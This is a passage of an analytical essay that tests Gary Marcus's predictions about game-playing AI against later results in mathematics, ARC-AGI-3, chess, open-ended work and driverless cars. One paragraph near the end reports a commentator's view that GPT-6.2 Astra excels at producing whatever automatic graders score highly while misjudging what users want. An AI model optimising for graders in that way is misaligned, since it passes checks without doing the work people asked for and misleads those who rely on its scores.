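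In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why such transfer happens. They trained a model only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The share it solved at least once was 16% before this training, 23% after imitation and 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had made the model's chains of calculation and checking longer, but it had also made the model less likely to try an idea and abandon it. When the researchers added a reward for unusual correct solutions, the share rose to 36%.

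The puzzles contained no mathematics, so Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gains to the model getting better at searching and checking what it had already learned. That seems right, but the model was trained to imitate solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model, which may have passed on habits learned from mathematics.

These experiments go beyond anything Marcus had seen in 2018, when he wrote that there was no evidence AlphaZero could transfer learning even from one game to another. But all of them used fairly small models that had already been trained on a great deal of text, and the games improved how those models used what they had learned from it. The experiments therefore do not show that games can supply knowledge of the world.

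### The forecast for 2029

DeepMind's game-playing systems used deep reinforcement learning, which combines neural networks with reinforcement learning. In August 2019 Marcus predicted that within ten years people would conclude that the method "was overrated in the late 2010s". He guessed that it would be a useful and widespread tool "but not a world-changer", and noted that DeepMind had not yet found a large-scale commercial use for it.

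The forecast has almost three years left to run, but its second part already looks doubtful. Maniparambil and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming. Companies use the technique to train their leading models, so it now has a practical use.

Whether reinforcement learning was overrated is harder to judge, because that depends on what people expected of it in the late 2010s. Anyone who thought then that reinforcement learning from a blank slate would lead to general intelligence overrated it, since its later success depended on models trained on text. Marcus allowed that it might produce deeper results if researchers combined it with other techniques. But the neglected research he wanted to fund was on how children learn from little data, and the text-trained models used far more data than any child ever sees.

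### Mathematics as a verifiable domain

The methods from games have gone furthest in mathematics. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean's language.

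On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results produced by an unreleased model. Marcus (2026) replied the next day, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence), or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificially generated training data in a verifiable domain, with no generality at all. He said nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had not explained its procedure or disclosed how often it failed.

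The distinction is fair, and Marcus did not need to redefine anything to make it. Proving a given statement in Lean meets Herbert Simon's old definition of a well-structured problem, since it has a definite test for a solution and a known set of permitted steps. This makes it closer to Go than to running a business. Practice in Lean also requires no physical trials, and a failed proof uses only computing time. Success at proofs is therefore compatible with claim B, although it shows that closed problems include some of the hardest and most valuable intellectual work people do. Lean cannot check whether a statement is worth proving.

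Still, "no generality at all" probably doesn't describe training on mathematics accurately. The copy that Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained on 100 mathematics problems improved by six points on Reasoning Gym, most of which is not mathematics of that kind. How far such gains extend is still "actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). Researchers also usually measure transfer with questions that have definite answers, because those are easy to mark, so most of the available evidence doesn't show how a model handles problems whose answers nobody can check.

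### Who gets the credit

Marcus can accept nearly all these successes and still cite them as support for his own view. He had already classed DeepMind's Go programs as hybrids because they use tree search, and in 2026 he called Lean a symbolic system too.

Sutton interprets the same evidence differently. "The Bitter Lesson" names search alongside learning as a general method, so tree search supports his argument too. Marcus asks whether a component works with explicit symbols, while Sutton asks whether it contains human knowledge about the particular problem. Tree search works with explicit symbols but doesn't contain that kind of knowledge. MuZero, which kept the search but discarded the rules, fits Sutton's account slightly better.

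Removing a component tests its importance better than pointing out that it is there, and the later evidence of this kind favours learning. DeepSeek tried adding tree search, as in AlphaZero, but gave it up. A written solution can branch in far more ways than a game of chess, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a network to judge half-finished solutions. R1's training still has a symbolic part, the program that marks the answers, but that program does none of the reasoning, and the finished model can solve problems without it. Some hard problems can also be solved without a proof checker. In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without Lean.

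Marcus is right that automatic verifiers have been very useful, and they are symbolic. But neither MuZero nor R1 has built-in representations of objects, causes or places, so their successes give little support to his larger proposal about innate structure.

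## How general agents and language models fare in unfamiliar settings

An agent trained on enough different games might cope with one it has not seen in training. DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early step towards such general agents. It was a single network that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm, and it learned mostly by imitating recorded examples.

### Agents trained on many games

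*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent trained by reinforcement learning on an enormous pool of computer-generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. AdA and human players were each given several tries at 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on, and AdA improved with practice about as fast as the people did. The connections in its neural network stayed fixed while it played, so it adapted only by using its memory of earlier tries. AdA needed only a handful of attempts to adapt, whereas Marcus had thought that AlphaGo would need millions of games to adjust to a smaller board.

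But the 30 tasks took place in the world AdA had trained in, with the same controls and physics. They resemble the numbers 6 and 14 in Marcus's digit-copying experiment, which were new combinations of things that had varied during training.

SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent, faced a bigger change because DeepMind tested it on two games left out of its training. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), DeepMind trained a small version of its Gemini language model on recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments. The two test games were Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game.

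SIMA 1, the previous version, completed only two of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while SIMA 2 had some success at 26. For comparison, DeepMind recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded at roughly 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. DeepMind describes SIMA 2 as approaching that level. This human baseline is low, because people learned each game within two or three tasks and the researchers counted only their first attempts. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly.

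SIMA 2's training on games was necessary but far from sufficient. Without it, the same small Gemini model completed only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger one completed 7.0%. But the agent also relied on what Gemini had learned from text and images, which include a great deal about Minecraft. DeepMind now agrees with Marcus about the older agents that researchers trained from scratch. It contrasts SIMA 2 with these "brittle" agents and cites the altered Breakout games as its example.

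DeepMind also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model can propose tasks and another can score videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores eventually passed 50, the threshold for success. This partly solves the problem that open-ended environments provide no score, but the agent's learning is limited by the scoring model's accuracy, and practice in a video game is still cheap and harmless.

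### Games without instructions

SIMA 2 was given its goal in its instructions, but players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, have to discover the goal themselves. They see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. They aren't told what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning, so they have to work these out by experimenting and then plan a way to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require players to combine what they have already learned.

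The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out a scoring rule that rewards learning from little experience. For each level a model completes, its score depends on how many actions it took compared with a typical successful person:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore scores 1%. The score stops rising once a model is moderately more efficient than the person, and later levels count for more. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

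When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups (ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

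The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games, and people playing them can remember their own reasoning too, so the 100% seems a fair measure of the whole system. The foundation had better reason to distrust aids built with particular games in mind. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

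These results answer one part of Marcus's argument. AlphaZero's designers had to supply the rules of each game, and MuZero needed an enormous amount of play to learn a substitute for them. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar rules while playing, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. AI game players therefore no longer always need a huge number of trials in each new setting. Astra still cost about $340 per game on the adapted setup, while the human testers earned roughly $13 per game plus a $5 bonus for finishing it.

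It is less clear how far the skill extends. ARC Prize says that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Nothing changes until the player acts, the list of actions is short, and a mistake sets the player back only a few moves. Developers may also have trained models on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour numbering without being told about it. The ARC-AGI-3 games used for official scoring are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but doesn't rule it out. A team called Tufa Labs scored 72.56% in the foundation's 2026 competition (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026), so a high score is possible for a system entered specifically to solve these games.

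While playing, Astra wrote compact notes in a code of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When it could run programs, it wrote small maze solvers and planners for particular games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product built explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had urged for years. He added that the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

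Marcus can fairly claim he was right that symbols are useful. The case for innate structure gets much less support, because Astra devised its notation during play and nobody had built in a representation of each game. OpenAI had disclosed too little about the system for Marcus or any other outsider to say what its designers had built in.

### Illegal moves at chess

In June 2025, Marcus argued in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models lack world models, which he defined as lasting internal records of some set of things that a system updates as they change. Chess programs have kept such a record, a list of which piece stands where, since Alan Turing designed his in the 1940s. Marcus argued that language models instead imitate familiar openings and start to make illegal moves once the position becomes unfamiliar.

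Marcus took most of his examples from other people's games. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then tried to make such a move during a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to attempt illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus played noughts and crosses against Grok 3 using y and z in place of X and O. He won in four moves, but Grok failed to detect the win and kept playing. In August 2025 Marcus reported, citing Acher, that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules of chess.

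Marcus argued here that playing chess badly proves a great deal, which is consistent with his long-standing view that winning at it proves little. A narrow program can win by searching, but any player who keeps track of the board should rarely attempt an illegal move, so frequent illegal moves suggest that the player has lost track.

Marcus can treat illegal moves as strong evidence that a system doesn't track the board only if he also accepts a long run of legal play as evidence that it does, though not as evidence of general intelligence. As an invented example, suppose that a system that tracks the board makes an illegal move in 1% of its games, and a system that doesn't makes one in 50%. A single game with an illegal move then favours the view that the system doesn't track the board by 50 to 1. A game without one favours the opposite view by only about 2 to 1, but ten such games in a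 row favour it by more than 900 to 1, if the games are independent.

Marcus also goes too far when he infers from illegal moves that a language model has no record of the position. The model usually plays from a written list of moves, which is closer to blindfold chess than to looking at a board, and people playing blindfold also lose track of the pieces. An illegal move may therefore come from an imperfect record. Marcus wrote that he knew of only one solid case of a full board model inside such a system, for the game Othello, but there was already another for chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained a small language model only on records of chess games and could read the position of nearly every piece from its internal activity. This shows that predicting text can produce a good record of the board, but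 not that ChatGPT's is equally good, since Karvonen's model specialized in chess.

Language models were still weak at chess in the summer of 2026. Commenting in July on the chess benchmark ChessBench, jonathan (2026) wrote in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that they played barely at a novice level and sometimes made illegal moves. GPT-6 Astra came out about five weeks later. Whether or not it plays chess well, its notes on ARC-AGI-3 contradict Marcus's broader 2025 claim that language models never form proper models of anything.

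### Open-ended work

Marcus's 2025 essay quotes a more demanding test from Peter Voss, one of the people who coined the term AGI. Voss would put an AI with a general college education into a few randomly chosen remote jobs and see whether it learned them as well as a person given the same time and help. In an early trial of this kind in 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop, which lost money. Claude agreed that an employee discount made little sense when almost all its customers were Anthropic employees. It announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

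Models have improved a great deal since then. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Writers at the newsletter Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical task they could think of and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Models have also improved at work that no program can grade. In *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (2026), the developer Lex Toumbourou describes making a fighting game from a child's drawings. The version he had made with earlier models by June was dull after a couple of minutes. In November, Fable 5.2 produced a complete version with several levels in one go, and he thought it was a lot of fun. This is one person's opinion, but his test was close to what people want from open-ended work.

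OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra in November as a model for people's hardest projects and reported record scores on tests of professional and scientific work. Two early testers criticised it on the day of its release, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst model release ever, and Matt Shumer, a former head of the AI company HyperWrite, found it practically unusable. Browne still praised its use of computers, its work on games and 3D graphics, and its skill at finding problems that other models had missed.

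Mowshowitz found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. Weak benchmark results can't explain the complaints, since the model is level with Fable 5.2 on the research group Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Mowshowitz thinks that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. He also describes it as very good at producing whatever an automatic grader will mark highly. Astra, the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, can therefore work out the hidden goal of a small game and still misjudge the goal of the person it is working for. In a game, the end of the level confirms that a guess was correct, but an employer may not know exactly what would count as success until they see it.

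These impressions come from people who chose their own tasks, and a controlled comparison might give different results. But they fit Marcus's expectation, which he wrote about in September, that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, would perform best in verifiable domains.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to expect the same. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model already knows enough about it and something can tell exactly whether an answer is correct. Software often meets both conditions, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. On this account, an agent can finish a day-long software task and still misjudge a short request, because a task's length matters less than whether anyone can easily check the result. However, the paper predates Astra. It described even the latest models as having "limited ability to cover novel domains", but within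 six months Astra was learning the paper's games in fewer actions than people.

Marcus has also set a standard in advance, which guards against shifting it later. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would manage ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, making a Nobel-level discovery, and mastering the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. ARC-AGI-3 closely resembles the video game task, but its puzzles are much smaller than commercial games.

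### Cars and robots

Marcus's first example in 2016 was household robots, which remain harder for AI than software. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, which Mowshowitz reports is about double the previous best.

Marcus's other example was driverless cars, which he described as "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto but unreliable in snow, in rain or among the more aggressive drivers of New York. He wondered whether a car would stop and wait for a parade. He said all these problems could be solved eventually, and worried that in ten years people might have cars that managed some motorway driving but that nobody could trust.

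Driverless taxis passed that point before the ten years were up. By the end of 2025, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in American cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. If Marcus's remark that brute-force methods would not extend to driving in the streets was a prediction about what machines could do, this is strong evidence against it. It is weaker evidence against claim B, because Waymo combined learning with detailed maps, several kinds of sensor, simulation and years of supervised driving, rather than simply applying the Atari method to a car.

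Waymo also made the problem smaller by opening one city at a time, and in 2025 it served only cities with little snow. Staff can advise a car remotely when it is unsure, so it can handle some surprises without understanding them. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But some cars requested confirmation from staff, and a surge of these requests delayed the answers, so cars blocked the streets while they waited.
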